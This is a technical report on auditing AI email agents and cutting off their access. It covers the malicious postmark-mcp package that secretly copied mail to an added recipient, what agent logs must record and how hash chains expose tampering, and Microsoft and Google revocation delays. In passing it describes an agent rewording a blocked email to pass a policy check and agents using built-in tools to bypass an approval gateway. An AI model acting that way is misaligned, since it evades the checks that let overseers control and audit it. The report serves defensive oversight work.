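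According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, users commonly set their software to run the latest version of a tool server, and those who did so with this package began leaking email without knowing it. A user who had reviewed version 1.0.15 and stayed on it would never have received the code that added the hidden recipient, because npm doesn't allow anyone to change a version after publication. Postmark's current setup instructions for its official package, `@activecampaign/postmark-mcp`, don't specify a version either, so an organisation should add one.

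Version numbers were less helpful for finding malicious copies afterwards. In the code Snyk published, the tool server reports its version to the agent's software as 1.0.0, although it was really 1.0.18. The package's description file, as Snyk reproduced it, gives 1.0.14, which would make it a clean version. Snyk doesn't explain the discrepancy, and it may be a copying error. An administrator searching a company's computers for "1.0.16 or later" might have missed malicious copies, so it was safer to remove every version.

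Postmark has since made its official server easier to identify in its logs. According to Postmark's 2026 review of the project, requests now carry the name and version of the agent software that connected, and an operator can add a label to distinguish several installations. The server's own log masks email addresses by default, keeping only the first and last characters before the @ sign. Because alice@example.com and anne@example.com look identical in that log, an auditor comparing recipients should take the requested addresses from the agent trace.

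## The Auditable Agents study: what a log must contain and how to show it is unaltered

Comparing recipients exposes the postmark-mcp package only because the agent trace and Postmark's log both list recipients and share a message identifier. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out more generally what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a verdict on an agent.

"Auditable Agents" gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside API, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. The company has to find out what happened, whether a rule was broken, and who or what was responsible.

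### Five conditions for a verdict

An auditor first needs to recover the action itself. If the log entry records only that the agent called its email tool successfully, the auditor knows that an email went out but not who received it or what it contained. A log can include every relevant action but almost none of the necessary fields, so Nian and colleagues separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields preserved for each one.

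The record also has to cover the whole run, including blocked attempts. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first version of an email, the agent changed the text, and a person approved the second version. If the log contains only the successful send, the email looks routine, and the auditor won't know to ask whether the agent reworded it to get past the check.

The third condition is that someone can check the record against the company's rules. Nian and colleagues limit this to rules a program can apply, such as requiring approval before a tool runs. They leave out rules that depend on meaning, such as not disclosing information that could identify the customer. The complaint in their own scenario is very close to that example. A good log could show that the agent sent the email without approval, or just after opening the customer's file, but a person would still have to read the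 email to decide whether it disclosed too much.

A log must attribute responsibility for each email by connecting it to the user who asked for the work, the agent, any sub-agent, the tool and the service. Logs often record only the service.

Finally, the evidence must be intact. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection as 0 if it has none, 1 if the log only accepts additions, 2 if its entries are linked by hashes, and 3 if it has digital signatures.

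"Auditable Agents" argues that all five conditions are necessary because each can fail while the other four hold. It concedes that it has not proved the five are enough, and it gives no guidance on what score is good enough for a given organisation.

### One missing field can make a rule undecidable

Suppose the company's rule is that customer data may leave by email only after a person has approved the message. Checking the rule requires the recipient, the type of data, the approval, and the times of the approval and the send. If the company has logged 100,000 emails with everything except approvals, it can't check the rule, and another 100,000 entries without approvals wouldn't help.

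Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields a rule requires, and R the set of fields that the log preserves about the relevant steps:

the rule is decidable only if F ⊆ R

If R lacks even one required field in F, the condition fails and the result is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". "Auditable Agents" calls this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the paper's definition of decidable. The condition is also too strict for some individual emails. If the recipient works for the company, the email complies whether or not anyone approved it. A missing approval field matters for external emails, which the rule exists to cover.

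Nian and colleagues point out that a log may not distinguish an approval step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Google's "User approved" field has this weakness, since a blank can mean several things. A better log would record "no approval requested" or "approval refused" instead of leaving the field blank.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a sequel from the same group, applies the idea to a firm that says a person approves every external email. The firm's written policy covers only external emails with attachments. Each one needs a permission from the authorization server, which a signed-in person approved beforehand and which names the recipient and the attachment's hash (a short fingerprint of the file). The auditor has three logs for March 2026, from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. Zhao invented the records for teaching.

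| Email | What the logs contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Approval for this recipient and attachment, then delivery four seconds later with a matching hash | Complies |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but no permission in the server's complete log | Violates |
| tx-31 | No permission in any surviving log, but the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable |
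| A fourth email | Delivery from the agent's account, but no entry in the agent's signed log | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

The second email alone disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim would require matching every relevant delivery in March to a permission. An incomplete log can therefore show that an agent broke a rule, but not that it always followed one.

### The minimum record for an email

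Nian and colleagues don't list fields for email, but most of the fields in the table below follow from their conditions. The last column gives the record an investigator should prefer for each field.

| Field | Question it answers | Preferred record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, and who gave it | What did someone ask the agent to do? | Agent trace |
| Agent and user identity | Which agent acted, and for whom? | Identity service's log |
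| Credential identifier (never the credential itself) | What should an administrator revoke, and what else did the agent do with it? | Provider log |
| Requested recipients | Where did the agent try to send the email? | Agent trace |
| Actual recipients, including blind copies | Where did the email go? | Provider log |
| Text and attachments, or their hashes | What did the email disclose? | Mail archive |
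| Approval, with the approver, time and exact email approved | Did a person agree to this email? | Authorization server or a separate approval system |
| Failed and blocked attempts, with the rule applied | Did the agent try to get around a refusal? | Policy check's own log |
| Message and correlation identifiers | Which entries in other logs concern this email? | Every log |
| Result and time | Did the service accept the email, and when? | Provider log |

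The approval has to identify the exact email because an agent could obtain approval for one draft and send another. A log can also easily omit the requested recipients. Zhao found that an Internet standards draft on agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, including the requested action but not its recipient. A developer could meet that minimum by recording each action only as "send email".

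The policy service in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) is a useful model for logging failed attempts. It writes an entry for each call, whether it allows the call, denies it or holds it for a person to review. Each entry contains the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an identifier that links the request to its record. An auditor needs the policy version because a rule may have changed since the email was sent.

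*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight groups of log fields: the proposed action, policy checks, human approval, what ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the code it was running, and any delegation from another agent. The code group includes a hash of each tool, which would have identified the installed version of postmark-mcp despite the conflicting version numbers. The "what ran" group would not have revealed the theft, because it records the request before the package altered it.

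The recorder deliberately omits the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Reasoning is also weak evidence of why an agent acted, as the AI Village's logs showed. The instruction the agent was given is harder to do without, but it isn't one of the eight groups, so an organisation using this design for email should add it.

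Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether separate fields make a log easier to search. They planted one relevant policy check in a synthetic log. A text search returned 79 matches, while a search of the policy field returned only the relevant check. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident should expect a smaller advantage.

### The study's three blocks of evidence

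Nian and colleagues support their position with results from three tools, all of which members of the group helped to build.

#### 617 security findings

The first tool, presented in *Agent Audit* (2026), scans an agent's Python code and configuration without running the agent. It produced 617 security findings in six open-source projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of them critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of all the findings concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

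The scan found basic security gaps, not missing log fields. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such gaps are unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan didn't test any project's records.

The 617 findings are also potential flaws rather than confirmed ones. When the group ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, it returned 680 findings, and automated sorting dismissed 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those arose because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design, so the proportion may differ for the other six projects. *AgentLens* (2026), an outside study, argues that a flaw found by scanning code may be impossible to trigger in a real run. It reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a program for building agents.

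#### 8.3 milliseconds per call

The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed log entry. The median delay over 1,000 consecutive calls was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes one to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% even to a one-second response.

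Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that its developers had selected, and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Those harmless calls were database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing, so the error rate for ordinary business email could be quite different. The 8.3 milliseconds doesn't include any wait for a person to approve a call, which might be hours.

A checkpoint like this can only log the calls that reach it. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested a similar gateway with two agent programs and left their built-in tools switched on. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway. An email agent should therefore have no other credential for the mailbox and no browser signed in to it.

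#### Recovering authorship without logs

The third block concerns text written by several agents whose logs are gone. In the method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its word choice as it writes. An auditor with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage.

With four to six agents, the method attributed about 82% to 87% of the text's tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it achieved 21.5% to 24.5%, while the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%.

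This could help if several agents contributed to the customer email and the company wanted to know which one added the confidential paragraph. It can't recover the recipient, the approval or the time, and it works only if the keys were in use when the agents wrote the text. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't check rules or repair altered records.

The three blocks also remain separate. The group has not yet carried out a complete audit of a single deployed agent with known violations.

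### How a hash chain exposes an edited entry

A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a different value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same one. A hash chain uses this to link each log entry to all the entries before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Suppose the log contains three events:

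- e₁: the agent reads a customer's message
- e₂: the agent sends the customer's details to an outside address
- e₃: the agent deletes the copy in the sent folder

Starting from a fixed value h₀, the software stores these hashes next to the entries:

h₁ = H(h₀, e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

If someone changes the recipient in e₂ to a colleague's address, the h₂ that an auditor recalculates from h₁ and the edited entry won't match the stored h₂. If that person also replaces the stored h₂, the mismatch moves to h₃.

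But the culprit can also recalculate h₃. The function is public, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can produce a new chain that verifies. The defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the culprit can't change it.

| What happened to the log | Chain alone | Chain with h₃ kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited e₂ and left the later hashes | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone edited e₂ and recalculated h₂ and h₃ | Not exposed | Exposed |
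| Someone removed e₃ and h₃ | Not exposed | Exposed |
| The software never recorded e₂ | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| The software recorded a false recipient in e₂ | Not exposed | Not exposed |

A secret key makes recalculation harder. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain in which computing each hash requires a key. It reports that the check detected all five kinds of tampering in every trial, with 100 trials of each kind on logs of ten entries. However, the deletion test removed an entry from the middle. If someone removed the last entry, the remaining nine would presumably still verify.

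Another advantage of digital signatures is that an outsider can check them without the secret key. But if the agent's own computer holds the signing key, an attacker who controls that computer can sign false entries. A signature also can't reveal changes made to a log before it was signed. Surapani and colleagues add that a signed approval proves that someone used a particular key, but not that the person understood or intended what the agent then did.

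#### Agent Flight Recorder's tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed tampering with the final event because each entry in their design stores only the hash of the entry before it, and no later entry existed to check the last one.

The Auditable Agents study then grouped the events into batches of 100 and combined the hashes of each batch into a single value, called a root. This exposed the changes at all ten positions but not a forked log, in which an operator keeps two complete histories and shows a different one to each party. To catch forks, the study published the roots on a public blockchain, where neither party could later replace them.

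Hashing is a small part of an auditable agent's overhead. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. That is far less time than Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds, probably because the recorder doesn't send each call to a separate service for a policy check.

"Auditable Agents" estimates that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network. The newest events have no outside protection until their batch is complete. An agent that deletes a message every two seconds would take 200 seconds to fill a batch of 100, and an attacker who took over the computer in that time could still change those entries.

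Most organisations probably don't need a blockchain to show that a log is unaltered. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain in storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits, and that two parties can rely on an outside timestamping service if they both trust it. A blockchain is more useful when a company and its customer disagree about an email and never chose a neutral record-keeper.

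### A log can be unaltered and still be wrong

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the last two rows of the hash chain table. They added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's log and made the agent's software falsify that log. In 14 runs the software left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain verified in all 28 runs, but a second log of the traffic between the software and the model, kept outside the software's control, exposed the falsification every time.

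Records also lose information by accident. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the software rejected them and saved neither the model's reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the records suggested that anything was missing.

Careful reading detects alterations much less reliably than comparison with a second log. Dai and colleagues gave people altered and unaltered records, and the readers' majority vote identified only 37% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. In a later test, automatic comparison with the outside log found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

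All of these were short coding tasks. Email agents have an advantage because the provider already keeps a log that the agent's software doesn't write. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) goes further and proposes that the service receiving a request sign a receipt for it, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner would then have evidence that neither the agent nor the company running it could change without being detected. An email provider would have to adopt the scheme first, but an organisation can already compare its agent traces with its provider logs.

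### Full content or a hash?

A log with the full text of every email is a second copy of the mailbox. It may contain medical details or passwords that the owner has since deleted, and the people who run the logging system may have had no access to the original. Surapani and colleagues warn that complete agent logs become valuable targets for thieves.

Storing a hash instead avoids most of this. If the supplier produces an email, the auditor can hash it and check whether it is the one the agent sent. But if no copy survives, the auditor can't recover the text from the hash. Graeber's test email left no copy in the sent folder, so a company with only a hash would have had to ask the recipient for the text. A hash of something short and predictable, such as "Your test was positive", isn't private, because anyone who has it can hash likely sentences and look for a match. The organisation can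 prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing and sharing that value only with auditors, who need it to check an email.

Agent Flight Recorder keeps the full content but encrypts each event with its own key. The hash chain contains only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name. An auditor investigating three emails out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest. This protection depends on the operator's cooperation, because each batch also has a key that lets anyone who holds it derive the keys to all the batch's events. If a court ordered the company to hand over the batch key, it would get all 100 events in the batch rather than three.

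Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, which makes personal data hard to delete. Kodathala's gateway erases the encrypted content and leaves the entry in place, so the chain still verifies. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying one event's key isn't enough to erase the event, because the batch key can recreate that key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't promise that destroying keys satisfies data protection law, partly because the remaining details may still identify someone. For example, an email address in an unencrypted recipient field would identify the recipient.

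How much a log should record depends on the action. For a read, a message identifier is usually enough while the message remains in the mailbox. For a permanent deletion, the log or a backup may be the only place the content survives. For an email to an outside address, keeping an encrypted copy is worth the privacy risk, with a limited retention period (subject to any legal minimum) and a record of everyone who opens it. The company in Nian and colleagues' example would need that copy to find out what its agent had disclosed. If it had kept only a hash, it would have to rely on the person who complained for evidence.

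## How fast Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace cut off an agent

With good logs, an administrator can find the right credential and cancel it within minutes. But the agent may still be able to read and send mail for another hour or more, because cancelling a token does not change the copy the agent holds. How long this access lasts depends on what the mailbox service checks and how the administrator revoked access. In Microsoft 365, it also depends on an option that the agent's developer may not have turned on.

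### Why a cancelled token can still work

Microsoft's access tokens are signed, so a service can check them without contacting Entra, which issues them. An access token the agent already holds can therefore work for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the user's account and revokes the refresh tokens, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) by ERNW, a German security company. Microsoft gives the default lifetime as one hour, but ERNW puts it at 60 to 90 minutes, so it is safer to plan for 90.

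The simplest remedy is for the service to check the token with the issuer on every request. OAuth's standard method for this, called introspection, adds a request to the issuer for every request to the mailbox. ERNW reports that Microsoft thinks this takes too many resources at its scale, and Entra doesn't offer it.

Shorter token lifetimes avoid the extra requests. A five-minute token can keep working for at most five minutes after it is cancelled, but the agent has to renew it twelve times an hour. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

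*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) adds a revocation request to the original OAuth standard. A program sends its token to the authorization server, which invalidates it. Servers that support this request must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. If a server can revoke both, revoking a refresh token should also revoke the access tokens from the same grant.

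The revocation request is of limited use in an emergency. It has to come from the program that received the token, since its main purpose is to let programs clean up when a user logs out or uninstalls them. An administrator can't count on a misbehaving agent to send it. The server also returns the same success code for a token that was already invalid, so the reply doesn't prove that the request stopped anything. The request goes only to the authorization server, and Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that a service that checks self-contained tokens itself would need a separate message from the issuer, which their standard doesn't define. Entra doesn't support the revocation request.

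### Continuous access evaluation

Microsoft sends that missing message through continuous access evaluation (CAE), in which Entra notifies services of certain changes while a token is still valid. If an administrator revokes Maria's sessions while her agent holds a CAE token, Entra notifies Exchange. When the agent next presents the token, Exchange rejects it and directs the agent's software back to Entra, which prompts Maria to sign in again.

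Microsoft lists five events that trigger this for a user:

- an administrator disables or deletes the account
- someone changes or resets the password
- an administrator turns on multifactor authentication for the user
- an administrator revokes all the user's refresh tokens
- Entra's risk detection rates the user as high risk

Removing a user's consent to an agent is not on the list. ERNW also found that the multifactor event fires only for an older per-user setting, so requiring multifactor authentication through a modern policy doesn't end existing access.

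Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. ERNW measured the delay three times for each combination of service and event, trying the token every ten seconds until the service rejected it. SharePoint and Teams usually took 10 to 40 seconds. Graph took from a few seconds to several minutes, even for the same event. Exchange was the slowest. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the full paper behind the article, reports a typical delay of about five minutes for Exchange. Three measurements are too few for a guarantee, but five minutes is a reasonable planning figure for an email agent, whether it uses Exchange directly or through Graph.

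#### The agent's software has to ask for it

Entra issues a CAE token only to a program that declares it can handle one. Any other program gets an ordinary token, even for a service that supports CAE. ERNW found support in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens it could inspect. Exchange and Graph are among the 33, so the weak point for email is the agent's software, which may not declare support. Microsoft's own applications regularly asked for ordinary tokens, and a thief with a stolen refresh token can do so deliberately.

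CAE tokens also last longer, up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that expiry matters less because events now end access, but this is true only for changes on the list. If an administrator only removes consent, an agent with a CAE token might keep its access for a day longer than an agent with an ordinary one. ERNW received the longer tokens from only 7 of the 33 services. For people, an administrator can bring the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes with a policy on how often they must sign in. In *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, Farooque (2026) lists that control among those that don't apply to agent identities.

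Graeber's test email is an example of the ordinary case. His sign-in entry has the field "Is CAE Token" set to "False". One sign-in can produce several entries with different values, but this entry has the email's token identifier, so it describes the token used to send the email. Agent001 obtained the token at 15:26. If an administrator had revoked Matt's sessions at 15:30, the agent could probably have kept sending until some time between 16:20 and 17:00.

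Disabling Matt's account might have worked faster. ERNW describes earlier tests in which Graph rejected even ordinary tokens after the researcher Fabian Bader disabled or deleted the user. He ran each test only once, so an administrator would need to repeat them before relying on the result.

Administrators can find out in advance which of their agents use CAE by filtering the sign-in log. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that 30 days of a small organisation's logs contained CAE sign-ins for only three applications, none of which was Exchange.

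#### Agents with no user

The five user events don't apply to app-only access. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* describes a separate version for programs, which reacts when an administrator disables or deletes the program's identity or when Entra rates it as high risk. It works only for requests to Graph, the developer has to opt in, and it excludes managed identities, whose credentials Microsoft handles for the customer.

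That page covers an organisation's own applications but doesn't mention agent identities. Entra records a new agent identity as a service principal, its general term for a program's identity, so the same protection may apply. An administrator can find out by disabling a test agent mid-run and timing how long it takes for a request to fail.

### Microsoft's switches compared

| Action | Agents it reaches | Tokens already issued | Documented delay |
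|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one agent identity | That agent | Ordinary tokens may work until they expire | None stated for agents |
| Disable the blueprint | Every agent made from it | The same | None stated for agents |
| Block token issuance by policy | All agents, or those the policy selects | The same | Up to a day for a policy change, sometimes two hours |
| Revoke a user's sessions | Agents acting on that user's behalf | CAE tokens fail within minutes, ordinary ones last until they expire | Up to 15 minutes with CAE |
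| Remove consent | Agents that rely on that consent | Probably work until they expire | None stated |

**Disabling one agent** is usually the best first step. It blocks new tokens and keeps the identity and its details for investigators. Microsoft lets an agent's owner or sponsor (the person accountable for it) do this from their own account page, without an administrator. If the agent has its own user account, it makes sense to disable that too.

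**Disabling the blueprint** stops existing agents made from it and prevents new ones. This is the right choice when someone may have stolen the blueprint's credentials, but it is excessive when a single agent has misread an instruction.

**Blocking by policy** covers agents the administrator may not know about. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* gives three policies, which block agents using their own identities, agents using their own user accounts, and people signing in to agents. The third also stops agents from acting on those people's behalf. Blocking agents completely requires all three policies and an Entra ID P1 licence.

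Under Microsoft's instructions, administrators create each policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have blocked but lets it through, so anyone who follows them exactly during an incident will block nothing. As Farooque points out, the policies also act only when an agent requests a token. They don't apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create new agents, so a thief with the blueprint's credentials could still create agents, though a policy covering all agent identities should stop those agents from getting access. The delay of up to a day comes from copying policies to services such as Exchange, so Entra itself may start refusing new tokens sooner.

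The three policies may not cover an agent that has no agent identity. Some agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and many vendors' agents, are ordinary applications instead. A separate kind of policy covers ordinary applications, but Microsoft says it excludes vendors' applications that serve many customers. To cut those off, the administrator has to disable the application's entry in the organisation's directory.

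**Revoking a user's sessions** has no effect on app-only agents and signs the user out of everything else. It also leaves the user's consent to the agent in place, so if Maria completes a sign-in prompt out of habit a minute later, her agent will work again. Guest accounts don't get the faster cut-off because CAE doesn't support them.

**Removing consent** prevents that, but has little effect in the first hour because the agent's current token already contains the permissions. An agent can also inherit permissions from its blueprint, so removing a permission from the agent alone may not be enough. In Graeber's test, the consent covered every user in the organisation, so removing it would have affected them all.

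The fastest reliable way to cut off an on-behalf-of agent is to disable the agent identity and then revoke the sessions of the users it was acting for.

#### Two switches that do less than they appear to

The "confirm compromise" action in Entra's Risky Agents report only sets an agent's risk level to high. This blocks the agent only if the organisation already has a policy against high-risk agents. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that a similar command for ordinary applications triggers CAE. That helps only if the application's token supports CAE, and even then the application can sign in again unless a policy blocks it.

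Deleting an agent's identity may not cut it off faster than disabling it. *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, an administrator's blog post on michev.info, describes a 2024 test of deleting the identity of Microsoft's Graph Explorer tool. A CAE token issued for a signed-in user kept working for almost a day. A repeat of the test might turn out differently, because Microsoft published a post in August 2026 on instant revocation for programs' tokens. The administrator's post concludes that the administrator would have had to revoke the sessions of everyone who used the application. It adds that the list of those people is easier to get before the deletion, which is reason enough to leave deletion until last.

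### Google's switches compared

| Action | Agents it reaches | Tokens already issued | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| User removes the app | That app, for that user only | Should stop working | None stated |
| Administrator blocks the app | That app, in the chosen parts of the organisation | Should lose all access to Google data | None stated |
| Administrator revokes tokens | That app, for the selected users | Revoked | None stated |
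| Administrator deletes domain-wide delegation | A program with access to many users' mailboxes | Should stop working | Immediate |
| Administrator edits the delegated scopes | The same | Not stated | Up to 24 hours |

Google publishes fewer figures than Microsoft on how quickly revocation takes effect, and there appear to be no independent measurements for Gmail comparable to ERNW's. An administrator who needs a figure should revoke a test agent's access and time how long the agent keeps working.

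Maria can remove an agent she approved. Google (2015) noted that users and administrators had long been able to revoke an app's access. But she can't remove an agent that uses domain-wide delegation, because its access never depended on her consent.

An administrator can instead set the app to "Blocked", which according to Google means it can't access any Google data. Two details on the same page can defeat the block or delay it:

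- If one department already has its own setting for the app, such as "Trusted", a later block on the whole organisation doesn't override it. The administrator has to change the department's setting as well.
- A newly approved app may take 24 to 48 hours to appear in the list of apps. The administrator doesn't have to wait, because the console also accepts a client ID, which the Gmail log records within minutes.

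Google has a broader setting for cases where nobody knows which app is responsible. Changing Gmail from "Unrestricted" to "Restricted" revokes the tokens of every app the organisation hasn't marked as trusted. This stops an unknown agent and every other untrusted app that reads mail, but not an agent that an administrator has already marked as trusted.

Revoking tokens is more selective. In the investigation tool, an administrator finds the events in which users granted access, selects them and revokes the tokens. Google warns that users can grant access again, so the administrator should block the app first. The method also depends on the OAuth log, so an agent that Maria approved this morning or last winter may have no grant event to select.

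For domain-wide delegation, the administrator should delete the program's entry rather than narrow its scopes. According to Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation*, programs that depend on a deleted entry stop working immediately, whereas an edit can take up to 24 hours to take effect. Only a super administrator can delete or edit an entry, and some organisations require a second super administrator to approve the change. Those organisations should make sure they can reach two super administrators at night. Deletion also replaces the program's name in the list with a dash, so the administrator should copy the name, client ID and scopes first.

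### Is a password reset enough?

In Google Workspace, resetting a user's password cuts off many email agents. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* states that a password change revokes both the refresh tokens and the access tokens of applications with mail scopes. Gmail must therefore check more than a token's expiry time, at least for these applications.

The exceptions matter, though:

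- Programs built on Apps Script, Google's own scripting system, keep their access even if they read mail.
- App passwords, which are separate passwords for individual programs, keep working.
- A program connected through IMAP, an older protocol for reading mail, can continue until its access token expires, usually within an hour.
- Google (2016) also exempted apps installed through its Marketplace. The current instructions no longer mention this exemption, so it is unclear whether it still applies.

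An agent with domain-wide delegation should also be unaffected, because it uses its own credential rather than the user's. A script that resets the password to the same value may have no effect, since Google doesn't always treat that as a change.

In Microsoft 365, a password reset triggers continuous access evaluation (CAE), which stops an on-behalf-of agent within minutes if the agent's token supports CAE. A reset doesn't stop an app-only agent. In both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, a reset is worthwhile when someone may have stolen the password, but it doesn't replace disabling the agent.

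### How many emails can go out before the cut-off?

The damage from unwanted sending is a simple product:

emails sent = sending rate × exposure window

The provider's limits set the maximum rate at which an agent can send email. The University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Microsoft Exchange Online Limits* lists 30 messages a minute and 10,000 recipients a day for each mailbox. For Gmail, Nylas, a company that sells email software, reports a quota of 6,000 units per user per minute. Each sent message uses 100 units, so a user can send 60 messages a minute. These quotas apply to Google Cloud projects new since May 2026, and older projects may have different ones. Clean Email's *Gmail and Google Workspace Email Limits* puts the daily maximum for a paid account at 2,000 messages.

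Suppose again that Maria takes ten minutes to notice a problem and her administrator takes five to decide. Revocation then takes either five minutes, as in ERNW's Exchange tests, or 90 minutes, the longest an ordinary token lasts. The exposure window is therefore 20 or 105 minutes.

| Mailbox | Revocation takes 5 minutes | Revocation takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 30 messages a minute | 600 | 3,150 |
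| Gmail, 60 messages a minute | 1,200 | 2,000 (the daily limit) |

The Gmail row uses Microsoft's delays for comparison because Google hasn't published its own. The Exchange row is based on the assumption that the limit of 30 messages a minute also applies to agents that send through Graph. Palisade, an email security company, says Exchange may hold messages above the limit and send them in later minutes, so some could be sent after access is revoked.

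Few agents would send email at these rates by accident. The table's figures are closer to what a thief with a stolen token could send. An agent that wrongly answers one customer a minute would send 20 emails in 20 minutes, or 105 in 105 minutes.

Counting messages can also understate the damage. One Exchange message can have up to 1,000 recipients, so a thief could use up the mailbox's daily allowance of 10,000 recipients with ten messages in 20 seconds, faster than any revocation. Administrators can lower the number of recipients allowed per message. With a maximum of ten, the thief would need 1,000 messages and about 33 minutes, which leaves time to revoke access.

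An app-only agent with access to many mailboxes can send from all of them at once. Microsoft limits the external recipients of a whole organisation with this formula:

daily limit = 500 × (number of email licences)^0.7 + 9,500

An organisation with 100 licences can send to 22,059 recipients a day. An agent sending 30 messages a minute from each of 100 mailboxes would reach that limit in a little over seven minutes, before Maria had noticed anything. The organisation's own outgoing mail would presumably then be disrupted too.

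An agent can read messages faster than it can send them. By Nylas's figures, opening a Gmail message uses 20 quota units, so an agent can open 300 a minute, or 6,000 in the shorter window and 31,500 in the longer one. The daily sending limit doesn't apply to reading. For many mailboxes, the longer window would be enough to copy every message.

### An emergency sequence

Microsoft recommends detecting, responding, investigating and recovering, in that order. The steps below detail this sequence for an email agent and preserve the evidence.

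1. **Copy the entry that raised the alarm.** Note the time, the user, the agent's identifier or client ID, and the token identifier if the log has one. This takes a minute and shows what to disable. Don't wait for the slower logs.
2. **Disable the agent.** In Microsoft 365, disable the agent identity, or the blueprint if its credentials may be in the wrong hands. In Google Workspace, block the client ID and check for departments with their own setting. For domain-wide delegation, copy the entry's details and then delete it.
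3. **End the access it already has.** Revoke the sessions of each user the agent was acting for, or revoke its tokens in Google's investigation tool. The order matters, because an agent that is still enabled may obtain a new token.
4. **Check that it has stopped.** Look for successful requests after the time of step 3, allowing for the log's own delay. If a Microsoft sign-in entry has "False" for "Is CAE Token", assume that the token will work for up to 90 minutes from its issue. If that is too long, shut down the tool server or disable the user's account.
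5. **End the agent's process and save its trace.** Keep the computer and its files as they are, and make sure that no scheduler restarts the agent. Work it has already handed to other programs may continue.
6. **Export the provider logs**, starting with those that expire first, such as Entra's sign-in log.
7. **Look for what the agent left behind**, especially forwarding rules. Save a copy of each rule before removing it, since the destination address is evidence.
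8. **Replace the credentials**, and only then re-enable the agent or delete its identity.

If the agent is permanently deleting mail or sending it in bulk, steps 2 and 3 come immediately after noting the identifier. If a thief has been quietly reading mail for a week, the administrator can take ten minutes to find every credential the thief holds before cancelling any, because cancelling only some would warn the thief and leave the rest working.

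### False alarms and shared identities

Some alarms will turn out to be false, and the disruption they cause depends on what was disabled. Re-enabling a disabled agent identity restores its access. Re-enabling a user's account is slower, and Microsoft warns that Exchange typically takes another 35 to 40 minutes to recognise the change. If Maria's account were disabled over a false alarm about her agent, she would lose the use of her own email for most of an hour, which is a good reason to try disabling the agent's identity first.

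A shared identity makes the decision much harder. Suppose one agent answers 200 customers an hour from a support mailbox, and an alarm suggests that a thief is using its credential. Disabling it for an hour delays 200 replies if the alarm is false. Leaving it on for an hour allows up to 1,800 fraudulent emails if the alarm is real. With a 10% chance that it is real, the expected numbers are equal:

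- leaving it on: 0.1 × 1,800 = 180 fraudulent emails
- disabling it: 0.9 × 200 = 180 needlessly delayed replies

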